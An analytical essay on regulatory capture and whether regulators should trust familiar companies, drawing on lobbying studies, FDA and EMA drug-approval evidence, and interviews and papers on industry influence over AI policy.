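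The agency in Carpenter's model also has a perfect memory, whereas real agencies lose much of what their officials know about a company when those officials retire or move on. Carpenter suspects that high turnover does less harm to large companies, because a new official will already have heard of them. More applications may also teach officials very little about a company if they judge it by its first one and interpret everything afterwards to fit. Carpenter accepts that his result may not hold in that case.

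### What connections and expertise are worth in Congress

The agency in Carpenter's model learns from a company's products, so the model doesn't cover friendships between officials and company staff. Research on lobbyists does cover personal ties, and it allows a comparison between contacts and subject knowledge because lobbyists can offer clients both. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used official records to identify about 37,000 people who lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2008.

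Bertrand and colleagues treated a lobbyist as connected to a member of Congress if the lobbyist had given money to that member's campaign. Half of these gifts were $500 or less, so they read them as signs of an existing relationship rather than attempts to buy votes. The measure misses many ties. Of the 127 lobbyists they checked who had relatives in Congress, only about 39% had given to the relative's campaign. They counted lobbyists as specialists if at least a quarter of their work, by value, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

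The results show that lobbyists tended to follow the members of Congress they were connected to into new subjects. When a member moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists became more likely to take up defence issues. Depending on the method, they took up between 17% and 77% more of a member's new issues than the average. A lobbyist who relied mainly on knowledge of health policy would have had little reason to follow. The pattern held only when the lobbyist and the member belonged to the same party, and it was stronger among lobbyists who were not specialists.

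Expertise mattered too. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a typical member belonged to the opposing party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that members want information from specialists, since members looking only for allies would have no reason to prefer opponents who were experts. But these opposing specialists made up less than 8% of a typical member's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the member's own party made up 59%.

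Clients paid for lobbyists' expertise and connections, though more consistently for connections. They paid 3% to 5% more for work by a team that included a specialist in the subject, and 8% to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a member of Congress who dealt with it. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what each lobbyist added to the price across different teams, the premium for connections remained but the premium for specialists disappeared. Lobbyists with Republican ties also earned up to about 30% more when Republicans held power. But when an issue became busy, specialists in it did not earn more, and non-specialists moved in to do the extra work.

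These premiums reflect which asset is scarcer, not which one changes a legislator's mind. Suppose ten experts can explain a drug-pricing bill, but only one lobbyist can arrange a meeting with the committee's chair. The lobbyist can charge more than any of the experts, even if the chair bases her decision entirely on their explanations. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field, explain that it is very hard to measure what a company gets for its money, partly because successful lobbying often prevents a change in the law, which leaves no visible result.

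A more favourable explanation for the value of connections is that long acquaintance helps politicians judge which lobbyists to trust. In 2006 John Boehner, a Republican congressman, said that some lobbyists were honest and others were not, and that without long-standing personal relationships members of Congress had "no way" to tell the difference. He was hardly a neutral witness, since a newspaper later listed 21 lobbyists and consultants with strong ties to him. Bertrand and colleagues think connected lobbyists may be selling this kind of credibility, but their study cannot separate credibility from favouritism.

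These findings do not automatically apply to regulators. Unlike a member of Congress, who has to raise campaign money and can choose whom to meet, a drug reviewer has to read an application regardless of who sent it. Contacts should therefore matter less at a drug agency, although studies of bank supervision give reason to worry about personal ties among regulators too.

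## The view that regulators should not depend on trust

An official usually feels the same whether a company persuades her with a sound argument or with carefully chosen facts. She also cannot easily tell whether she believes a manager because he has been right before or because she likes him. Sceptics conclude that an official's confidence in a company is poor evidence about the company. Their strongest argument is that expertise and acquaintance, the two usual routes to trust, are also routes to regulatory capture. They want regulators to check what they can, punish companies that lie about the rest, and be wary of their own trust.

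### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The economist George Stigler started the modern debate about regulatory capture in 1971. A government can do things for an industry that its companies cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors and holding up prices. Stigler reasoned that companies will seek these favours and that politicians will supply them in exchange for votes and money. One of his examples was the board that regulated US airlines, which had not let any new major carrier start up since 1938. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that, in general, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

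Mancur Olson had explained in 1965 why the public rarely stops this. Suppose a rule that keeps out competitors costs 50 million customers $2 a year each and earns ten companies $10 million each. Each company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but few customers will give up an afternoon to save $2.

Trust plays no part in Stigler's account, because officials can grant companies favours without believing anything the companies tell them. His theory also made capture easy to allege, since almost any rule benefits some company. Carpenter and Moss's definition is harder to satisfy, because it requires evidence that regulation shifted away from the public interest and that the industry intended and worked for that shift.

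Suppose a safety agency halves the weight that ladders must bear in its tests, which saves ladder makers money. An investigator would first need an estimate that the extra falls will harm the public more than cheaper ladders will benefit it. She would then need letters, minutes or testimony showing that the makers wanted the change and pressed for it. She would also have to rule out that the agency would have made the change anyway, perhaps because new data showed that people rarely load ladders so heavily. This last step is probably the hardest, and without it she would have shown only that the rule suits the industry.

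Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good but less than it should. Dickinson treats the risk of capture as one reason to avoid laws aimed at particular technologies, and would leave AI largely to general law on harm, fraud and contracts. This conclusion follows more easily if capture is usually strong, because when capture is weak the public gains more from repairing an agency than from doing without one.

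Sceptics can recommend precautions without meeting this standard, just as a firm can require two signatures on large payments without evidence that its clerks steal.

### Capture through expertise

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture in 2010. According to Tran and colleagues, she was concerned that well-resourced participants in rule-making gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information. US courts can overturn a rule if the agency disregarded comments, so participants have good reason to submit everything they have.

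Suppose a company files 6,000 pages on a new pesticide. The official has 60 hours for the file and reads 40 pages an hour, so she can read 2,400 pages, or 40% of it. An environmental group can pay a toxicologist for one 40-hour week, enough to read 1,600 pages at the same speed. Both may miss the appendix reporting that farm workers fell ill. The official will probably start with the company's summary, and when she gets lost she will ask the company's staff, because they know the file best. Every page may be accurate, and she may come away impressed by the company's thoroughness.

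Registering tests is the remedy for selective reporting, but a company can still bury a failure among thousands of other results. An agency can reduce this danger by deciding in advance which few results must appear on the first pages and penalizing false or missing entries.

Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other organizations did in public comments to US agencies, so AI companies don't seem to rely on volume. Of 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the citations to commenters' own organizations' work. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. Of the articles businesses cited from their own research, 64% were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues think the danger of information capture through comments lies with a small set of organizations that repeatedly introduce their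 own evidence, not with industry as a whole. Citing one's own work isn't suspicious in itself, because an organization may have done the only research on a question, but an official who relies on that research then has no independent work to check it against.

### Capture through identity, status and relationships

Another legal scholar, James Kwak, used the idea of cultural capture to help explain how financial regulators behaved before the crisis of 2008. He argued that officials are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks, in passages that Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

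Suppose an official is deciding whether chemical plants need a second shut-off valve. An engineer at a celebrated company tells her a second one would add complexity and new ways to fail. He trained at her university, and she knows him from conferences. A shift worker she has never met writes to say the existing valve sticks. There is little evidence, and both could be right. She decides the engineer probably understands the system better and leaves the rule unchanged. Nobody has paid her or offered her a job, and she sincerely believes she followed the evidence.

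This kind of influence is strongest when evidence is lacking, because the official then has to rely on something else. It also fits poorly with Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since the engineer may never have planned to exploit a shared background. Wei and colleagues note that an industry can create such social dynamics or take advantage of existing ones. On a strict reading of the standard, a friendship that unintentionally skews a decision is not capture, although the public bears the same harm. Failing to prove capture therefore does not show that personal ties are safe.

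### What experts on AI policy said in 2024

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Their definition doesn't mention intent, so it is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's.

In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with researchers and with staff at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

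| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems, measures and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials, meet them privately and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Industry money and computing power shape the research officials read | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
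| Status | Officials defer to people they regard as experts or as important | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies fund campaigns or offer benefits such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall the work of rule-makers or standards bodies | 1 |

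Agenda-setting is the most awkward of these for anyone who wants evidence and argument to decide. If a company has chosen the question, an official can weigh all the evidence correctly and still reach the conclusion the company wanted. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British interviewee worried that reducing a political question to a technical one shuts out groups with a stake in it.

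Interviewees who worried about status said that some executives dismissed outside experts as outdated and claimed that people who actually build AI are not afraid of it. None of them suggested that officials identify with the AI industry as Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks.

Most of the interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Most feared this influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using rules against competitors. These are informed opinions from early 2024, and the sample was not random. The counts measure how often experts thought a channel of influence was important, not how much it changed policy. Nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the US, the UK or the EU, so the interviewees were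 mainly describing pressure on lawmakers rather than on officials deciding about products.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab, defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases that fit them in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The count shows that writers often describe such conduct, but it does not establish that any policy would have been different without it.

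Wei and colleagues mostly propose remedies that would make government less dependent on companies for knowledge. They want more technical staff in government and civil society, non-industry funding for academics and auditors, and reporting requirements that let officials verify what companies tell them. They would also involve other groups before anyone drafts a law, because early framing determines much of what follows. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure rules alone would do much, and many thought cultural capture had no good targeted remedy. Wei and colleagues suggest recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and warning them about cultural capture, which seems a modest remedy given that officials can't feel it happening.

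### Safety as a vehicle for capture

Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture, in which powerful organizations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The Longterm Wiki reproduces the paper's abstract.

Sincere advocates can help companies get rules that favor them. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they gained customers when shops closed. In the institute's comparison, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are established companies that would profit from rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

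Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, worry instead that safety work leads to too little regulation. They build on Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can use computer code to reduce the burden that the law places on them. In their account, AI companies first promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the promises look sufficient, and the science of testing as new, which makes binding rules look premature. Government institutes and academics then join the research, sometimes with company money, which makes the tests look even more rigorous, while the promises remain voluntary. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop an uncontrolled one.

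Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests necessarily fail to protect anyone. The two claims are also compatible, because a test can be reliable for one hazard and immature for another. An official can judge the argument from immature science by what a company uses it to justify. Immature tests are a good reason to keep pass marks out of law, but not to excuse a company from publishing the tests it ran or reporting its accidents, since neither duty requires a mature test.

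These worries can lead critics to see capture whatever a company does. If it supports strict rules, they can accuse it of shutting out rivals, and if it opposes them, of weakening oversight. An argument that fits both cases can't show capture, so critics first have to say which rules the public needs, as Carpenter and Moss require. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser.

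### Checking instead of trusting

Sceptics would rely on a regulator's own staff, tests and legal powers. In the earlier example, a company could save $2 million by hiding a bad result. If the regulator repeats one test in five, chosen at random, and repeating a test always exposes a false result, a penalty of more than $10 million makes hiding the result unprofitable on average. If repeating a test exposes only half of false results, the penalty must exceed $20 million. Unlike the loss of an official's confidence, this threat works on a company that plans to file only once, provided it will still have the money to pay.

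Regulators need people who can carry out random checks, and may have to hire them from the industry. In-house expertise protects an agency against information capture, but recruits may bring the industry's outlook with them. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies also sometimes help pay for technical posts in government. Another said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to adopt the most extreme regulation. This could be because experts see the flaws in bad proposals, or because they share the industry's assumptions.

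Outside auditors can add to a regulator's staff without adding to the government payroll, but auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Yew and Judge compare company-backed evaluation of AI to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate the bonds highly. A regulator can weaken this incentive by choosing the auditors itself and charging the whole industry for the cost. Independent funding does less to prevent cultural capture, because auditors may still meet company staff at conferences and come to share their views.

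A regulator can also appoint someone to argue against the company. In the pesticide case, it could give the environmental group's toxicologist a month instead of a week, along with the raw data and a duty to make the best case for refusal. The official would then hear about the sick farm workers from someone whose job was to find them. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing a union or environmental group into negotiations for a similar reason. Such a reviewer is also biased, and will raise weak objections along with strong ones, which the official still has to tell apart.

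In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would give these regulators a commercial reason to invent better and cheaper tests. The government would have to watch a small number of regulators instead of every AI system.

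The obvious objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, since private regulators need customers just as the rating agencies did. *Both eyes open* (2023) examines what incentives a government should give private regulators, and recommends rewarding them unless they miss unsafe conduct they should have caught. The paper does not model capture or claim to have solved it, but it argues that a market with many private regulators and overlapping responsibilities is more likely to avoid capture than a single public regulator.

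Overlap helps if two regulators examine the same company, because one can expose what the other let through. If each company picks only one regulator, a larger market of regulators mainly gives companies more chances to find a lenient one. The government also needs a way to tell good private regulators from bad ones. It can count cases of food poisoning, but if the danger is a rare catastrophe, strict and lax regulators will have the same clean record until one happens.

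*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator. It also warns that teachers, lawyers, healthcare providers and media companies, who may all lose income to AI, could try to turn a regulator against AI, a threat that most writing on capture leaves out. This could move policy as far from the public interest as capture does, though it would not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture because the regulated companies would lose.

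### What checking cannot replace

A regulator can test only for problems that somebody has thought of. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant notice that a pump sticks after workers use a particular cleaning fluid. The inspector's checklist doesn't mention the fluid, so she will learn of the problem only if an engineer tells her. If she refuses all contact outside formal inspections, she avoids being charmed by the engineers, but she also loses access to what they know. Managers at the New South Wales mines complained of this kind of loss.

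Moritz von Knebel describes the same dilemma for AI in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. People close to frontier development may be the only ones able to anticipate some new risks, but a regulator that relies on companies for this knowledge risks information capture. Von Knebel considers temporary staff exchanges and regulatory sandboxes, in which officials learn by supervising a company's trials. Both are partial solutions, and sandboxes could lead to preferential treatment for participating companies.

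Sceptics can accept contact between regulators and companies if officials treat what they hear as a lead to check, not as evidence. When coal mine safety directors took inspectors aside about a repair, the inspectors didn't have to trust them, because they could go and look at the equipment.

Checking also requires trust in the test. How strongly a pass indicates that a product is safe depends on how often unsafe products also pass. The official has to get that figure from the test's designer, who may have trained at the company or relied on its research.

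The regulator then has to trust the test's designer instead of the company. That can still be an improvement, because the designer usually has less to gain from a wrong answer, and the regulator can check the designer's work. It can mix 20 products it knows are unsafe in with the others and count how many pass. If the designer expected 20% of unsafe products to pass and 12 of the 20 do, the true figure is probably nearer 60%, and the regulator has learned this without relying on anyone's word. This works for contaminated food or faulty valves, because a laboratory can make bad samples to order. When nobody has yet seen the hazard, there are no known examples to mix in, and the regulator must again decide which expert to believe.

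## Why familiar drug companies get faster approvals

Large, established drug companies have often won FDA approval sooner than small ones. In Carpenter's 2004 model, this happens because the agency has less to learn about a company it already knows. But officials might also be favouring companies with political influence, or deferring to a company's prestige without learning anything about its drugs. Large companies might also submit better applications.

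A small company still waiting for its answer could not tell these explanations apart, and only favour comes close to capture.

### Why researchers measure review time

A new drug application is the file a company sends to the FDA after its main trials to request permission to sell a drug. Agency scientists examine the results, ask questions, and either approve the drug or tell the company what is wrong, though a refusal is seldom final.

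Researchers therefore tend to study how long approval took rather than whether a drug was approved. Ten of the 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* use speed as their main outcome. Data on refusals are also hard to get, since the law forbids the FDA from even acknowledging that a pending application exists. Many studies cover only approved drugs, so they leave out companies that never won approval.

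Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and the FDA works to deadlines. ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, gives the deadline as ten months, or six for a drug with priority status.

### How much familiarity explains

Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992. Companies that spent heavily on research and were less diversified got shorter reviews, as did larger companies and those that had filed more applications. In Olson's explanation, reviewers use these characteristics to judge a company's reputation or the quality of its application, which makes them less worried about approving a dangerous drug.

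In the working paper *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tried to measure how much of the advantage comes from familiarity. They collected data on 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved. Within 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of the applications from the largest companies and 15% of those from the smallest. Adding the unapproved drugs made the estimated effect of a company's sales about two and a half times as large, so earlier studies had probably understated this effect.

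They then took into account how many applications each company had made before. A company with about six more past applications waited roughly three months less. The number of past applications accounted for about 30% of larger companies' advantage, and 55% once they also allowed for mergers. They attributed up to 70% to familiarity together with "early entry", the advantage of being among the first to offer a drug for a disease.

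The 30% figure is better supported than the 55% figure, which counts the effect of mergers as familiarity. Merged companies won approval about seven months sooner, but that could also be because a merger produces a bigger company with more political weight. Carpenter and colleagues think a merger at first makes the FDA less sure of a company's quality.

The percentages also depend on which other factors are included. When Carpenter and colleagues added company age, disease type, FDA staffing and congressional politics, in a somewhat smaller sample, the effect of sales was slightly larger than it had been before they considered familiarity. Their estimates also imply that familiarity from earlier applications and mergers explained about 63% of large companies' advantage before the 1992 law, but only about 7% of the advantage they still had after it.

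Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, compared drugs approved from 1990 to 1995 and found that the FDA responded less to differences among companies after they began paying fees.

Staff numbers may matter as much as familiarity. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added, about the same reduction as a company gained from six earlier applications. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) reported that this study had found no evidence of faster approvals for larger, more powerful companies. The 2026 review describes the finding more narrowly, as no evidence that such companies gained more than others from the 1992 law, which is easier to reconcile with the working paper.

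The review also reports that Carpenter's published studies found that company characteristics had little or no influence on review times. The working paper therefore makes it plausible that familiarity explains part of the advantage, but its percentages do not reliably show how much.

### The first drug for a disease

The evidence on early entry is stronger. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010) examined 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The later a drug came in the queue for its disease, the longer the FDA took to approve it. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the queue was associated with a delay of 3.6 months.

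Carpenter and colleagues think this pattern arises because the FDA responds to patients, who campaign hard for a first treatment and less hard once they have one. Political pressure for AIDS drugs, for example, fell considerably after the FDA approved the first one, AZT, in 1987. Capture could also produce the pattern if the first companies in a market used their influence to hold up rivals, but this seems less likely because the pattern varied heavily by disease and not by company.

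Francisco Polidoro's research on 291 drugs suggests that the standards the FDA used for older drugs can delay newer ones (UT Austin News, *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals*, 2020). Officials who have reviewed several drugs for a disease may know better which questions to ask. So experience can lengthen a review as well as shorten it, at least when officials have learned about a type of drug rather than its maker.

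### Whether reviewers defer to prestige

*Arbiter of science* (J. W. Kim, 2012) examines 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with higher scientific status got faster approvals, even after Kim accounted for drug quality and the company's size, experience and political contributions.

An earlier draft of Kim's paper, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *FDA Serves Status*, defines a drug company's status as its share of all patent citations to drug companies over five years, because an organization that cites another's patent acknowledges that the other's work was important. In the draft, a company in the top 15% by status waited roughly 200 days less for approval than one in the middle.

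Kim found that a company's status in unrelated fields did more to speed approval than its status in the drug's own field. When a company applies to sell a heart drug, for example, a reputation for cancer research would help it more than a reputation for heart research. If reviewers were only learning which companies make good drugs, the reputation for heart research should help more, because it is a better guide to the application. Status also did not correlate strongly with the FDA's priority ratings, one of the observable signs of a drug's quality. Kim concludes that reviewers respond partly to a company's general scientific identity, and not only to technical concerns.

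Regulators could still be learning from a company's general scientific standing if it is a sign of a careful company, since that care should improve all its drugs. Carpenter's model allows for this because part of each product's danger is common to everything the company makes. The comparison between fields may also be uneven. If a company has ten patents in heart disease and 300 elsewhere, the smaller number gives a much noisier measure of status, and noise tends to make an effect look weaker than it is. The finding is hard to explain by learning alone, but it does not rule learning out.

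A company's status also mattered more for drugs that treat underserved diseases and after a major product withdrawal in the industry. Reviewers may rely more on a company's name when they are less certain. They may also want protection from blame if a drug turns out to be harmful. An official can more easily defend having relied on a famous company than on an unknown one, even if she didn't consider fame evidence about the drug.

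### Whether officials do favours

In the working paper, Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent support for the idea that political influence speeds up approvals. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute directly to American campaigns, got approvals about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies, which have had more time to build influence, waited longer than younger ones. Companies that lobbied more got faster reviews, but this advantage disappeared when the calculation included earlier applications.

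These tests could easily miss political influence. Olson suspected that foreign companies have better drugs on average, which could hide a political disadvantage. Lobbying figures were available only from 1997, so Carpenter and colleagues used spending in 1997 and 1998 to represent a company's influence as far back as 1979. They also acknowledge that most drug-company lobbying is unrelated to particular applications, such as when a company spends millions trying to change how the government pays for medicines. Spending figures can also miss informal help, such as a phone call about a company's application.

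Drug companies may also use their influence to get something other than a faster review. Barber and Diestre (2019), in *Pushing for speed or scope?*, studied 540 applications from 1998 to 2015. Lobbying for a broader drug led to a longer review, and lobbying for a faster review led to a narrower drug. A study of review times would therefore make a company that used its influence to get a broader drug look less influential than its rivals.

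More recent reports of favouritism are harder to dismiss. *Pharma lobbyists focus on a surprising new target* (Payne and Lawrence, 2026), a STAT News article, describes companies taking complaints about the FDA to the White House. Eli Lilly agreed to lower the prices of its weight-loss drugs and received three vouchers for faster reviews. Four FDA officials said the company kept mentioning this deal while the agency was reviewing another of its products, which had no voucher. The FDA approved that product, and a health department spokesperson said the decision reflected the consensus of career scientists.

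In another case, the FDA told Moderna that it would not review the company's new flu vaccine. Moderna's lobbyists complained to the White House, according to two people familiar with the matter, and the agency then reversed its decision. The White House denied any involvement.

Many of the sources are anonymous, and the article does not show that the FDA approved any drug it would otherwise have refused. But studies of older applications cannot rule out such favour today. The vouchers also make speed a worse measure of trust, because a company can get a fast review by cutting its prices, which gives the FDA no evidence about its drug.

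Even clear favourable treatment does not prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The vouchers rewarded companies for doing something the government wanted, and cheaper drugs may benefit the public. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for muscular dystrophy, after its advisory committee had voted against it. The official in charge overruled her scientists and cited a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. A critic can reasonably object to that reason, but to call the decision capture, they would still have to show that the company worked to bring it about and that the public was worse off. The case also does not fit the idea that officials favour the powerful, since the manufacturer was apparently in a fragile position.

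### Whether large companies file better applications

European evidence offers a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the European Union, stops its clock while a company answers questions, so researchers can measure the agency's time and the company's time separately.

Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers (2021), in *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, examined 96 applications for new cancer drugs. Excluding accelerated reviews, applications from companies with fewer than 500 employees took an average of 483 days, against 356 for larger companies. Most of the difference was time the small companies spent preparing their answers to the European Medicines Agency. The totals alone might have made the agency seem more suspicious of small companies.

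The small companies' applications were also weaker. Only 40% received a favourable opinion, compared with 93% for larger companies, and in every small-company case the EMA had major concerns about how well the drug worked. But the study included only ten small-company applications. It also excluded applications that companies withdrew, and large companies may be quicker to withdraw when they expect a refusal, which would inflate their success rate.

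Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, checked whether 814 FDA approvals of drugs for rare diseases had been matched by EMA authorisation by the end of 2023. For small companies, the odds of European authorisation were only 0.29 times those for large ones. This is weak evidence that the regulator favours big companies, because of the 271 approvals without a European counterpart, the EMA had refused only nine. Ding and colleagues concluded that in about three-quarters of these cases the company had never applied, perhaps for commercial reasons.

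American figures suggest how much difference the quality of applications could make. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks and Shamsuddin, 2014) covers 302 new drug applications. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 only after companies resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days.

Suppose the FDA approves 60% of experienced companies' applications and 40% of newcomers' on the first attempt, and approves the rest 435 days later. Experienced companies would then wait 87 days less on average, or about three months. This is as large as the advantage that Carpenter and colleagues found for a company with six more previous applications, even though officials in this example treat every company alike.

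### What would settle the question

The speed of a review is also a poor measure of how careful it was. Harvard Magazine reports that FDA approvals from 1993 to 2004 bunched up just ahead of the agency's deadlines. A drug's chance of approval was 3.4 times higher in the last two months before its deadline than earlier or later in the review. According to the 2026 review, drugs approved in those two months were more likely to need severe safety warnings or to leave the market for safety reasons. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline even when the review was long.

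A better study would include every application, even those the FDA refused or the company withdrew. It would also count the agency's time separately from the company's. Researchers would need situations in which the explanations predict different things. The table gives the predicted change in an established company's advantage.

| What changes | Better applications | Learning | Deference to prestige | Favour |
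|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers cannot see the company's name | None | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears, unless superiors intervene |
| Reviewers who know the company leave | None | Shrinks | None | May shrink |
| The company gains political connections but its drugs stay the same | None | None | None | Grows |

The FDA could test the effect of a company's name by giving two teams the same file, with the name removed from one copy. Some reviewers would guess the company from the drug, so the test would work best on less famous products. Carpenter and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity counts for less when FDA turnover is high, which would help show whether officials are learning about companies or companies are learning how to deal with officials.

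Researchers would also need to know whether patients suffered more harm than the FDA expected when it approved each drug. Counting injuries is not enough, because in Carpenter's model even a neutral agency requires a narrower safety margin from a company it knows, so that company's approved drugs could be slightly more dangerous on average. Drugs from familiar companies should turn out worse than expected more often than other drugs if officials have been deferring to a name or doing favours, but not if officials have learned accurately.

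## Whether meetings with the regulator help when the evidence is weak

Large drug companies file many applications, so they meet regulators often. A company that does better after a meeting may have learned what evidence to collect. But officials may also have grown attached to a project they helped with, or found it harder to refuse people they knew.

Approval figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but what a company does after the meeting sometimes can. When a regulator tells companies that their planned trials are badly designed, some fix the design and others do not. All of them have had the same kind of contact, so any difference in their results must come from something else. The EMA has published figures on such companies. The history of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in the United States involved far more contact with the regulator and far less new evidence.

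### How scientific advice works in Europe

A company developing a drug can ask the EMA for scientific advice on whether its planned studies would be good enough to support an application. For example, a company might plan to test a heart drug against a placebo for six months and measure blood pressure. The agency might reply that it will want a comparison with an existing drug and a count of heart attacks.

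Regnström (2017), in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, describes how the EMA advises companies, from inside the agency's advice office. At any stage, even after the drug is on sale, companies can ask about manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, trials in patients, and plans for managing risks. The EMA encourages them to ask specific questions and state their own position on each. A working party of up to 36 members and a chair, chosen for expertise, not nationality, prepares the answer within 70 days. The EMA's main committee on human medicines then reviews and approves it.

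That committee later judges the application, and Regnström says the advice reflects the standards it will apply. But the advice concerns the company's plans, not its results. It is also not legally binding, so a company can be turned down after following it or win approval after ignoring it.

Scientific advice is a clear case of formal contact, and the EMA presents it as more than a way to get better trials. Regnström's reasons for asking for advice include the chance to "establish a relationship" and familiarise regulators with the product.

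### Receiving advice and following it

Researchers at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), including Regnström, analysed 188 applications that the agency decided between 2004 and 2007. The agency approved 137 (73%), and the companies withdrew the rest or failed to win approval. In 59 cases the company had received advice on at least one of three features of its main trials: what they measured, what they compared the drug with, and how the company would analyse the results. The researchers checked whether the trials matched the advice.

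Receiving advice made no detectable difference to a company's odds of approval (approvals divided by failures), which were 0.96 times those of companies that received none. Following the advice made a large difference. Companies that followed it had 14.7 times the odds of companies that received no advice, while companies that did not follow it had only 0.17 times those odds.

The table shows the approvals behind these ratios, calculated from the published odds, alongside the European Medicines Agency's published figures for applications decided between 2008 and 2012.

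| Company's use of advice | Approved, 2004–2007 | Approved, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Received none on these features | 93 of 129 (72%) | 62 of 89 (70%) |
| Received and followed it | 38 of 39 (97%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Received but did not follow it | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Only one company that followed the advice in the earlier period failed, so the ratio of 14.7 is very uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 111. The later figures leave out 25 applications for which the agency could not tell whether the company had followed the advice. But in both periods, companies that asked for advice and ignored it did much worse than companies that never asked.

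### When a company changes its trial

The later study also recorded the trial design each company proposed when it asked for advice. Of the 118 designs the EMA could follow through to a decision, it had judged 39 acceptable and 79 unacceptable when it gave advice. Companies changed 50 of the 79 unacceptable designs in line with the advice, and 43 of the 50 drugs (86%) won approval. They left the other 29 designs unchanged, and 12 of the 29 drugs (41%) won approval.

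All 79 companies had dealt with the agency and been told their designs were unacceptable. If contact itself won approvals, it should have helped the 29 that didn't change their designs as much as the 50 that did. Those 50 did about as well as the companies whose designs were acceptable from the start and stayed that way, 84% of which won approval, so a poor first plan apparently did no lasting harm to a company that corrected it.

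The odds of approval were 43 to 7 (about 6.1) for the changed designs and 12 to 17 (about 0.71) for the unchanged ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.7. The changed designs were only about twice as likely to be approved, at 86% compared with 41%, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. The numbers are small, and a standard calculation gives a plausible range for the odds ratio of about 3 to 26.

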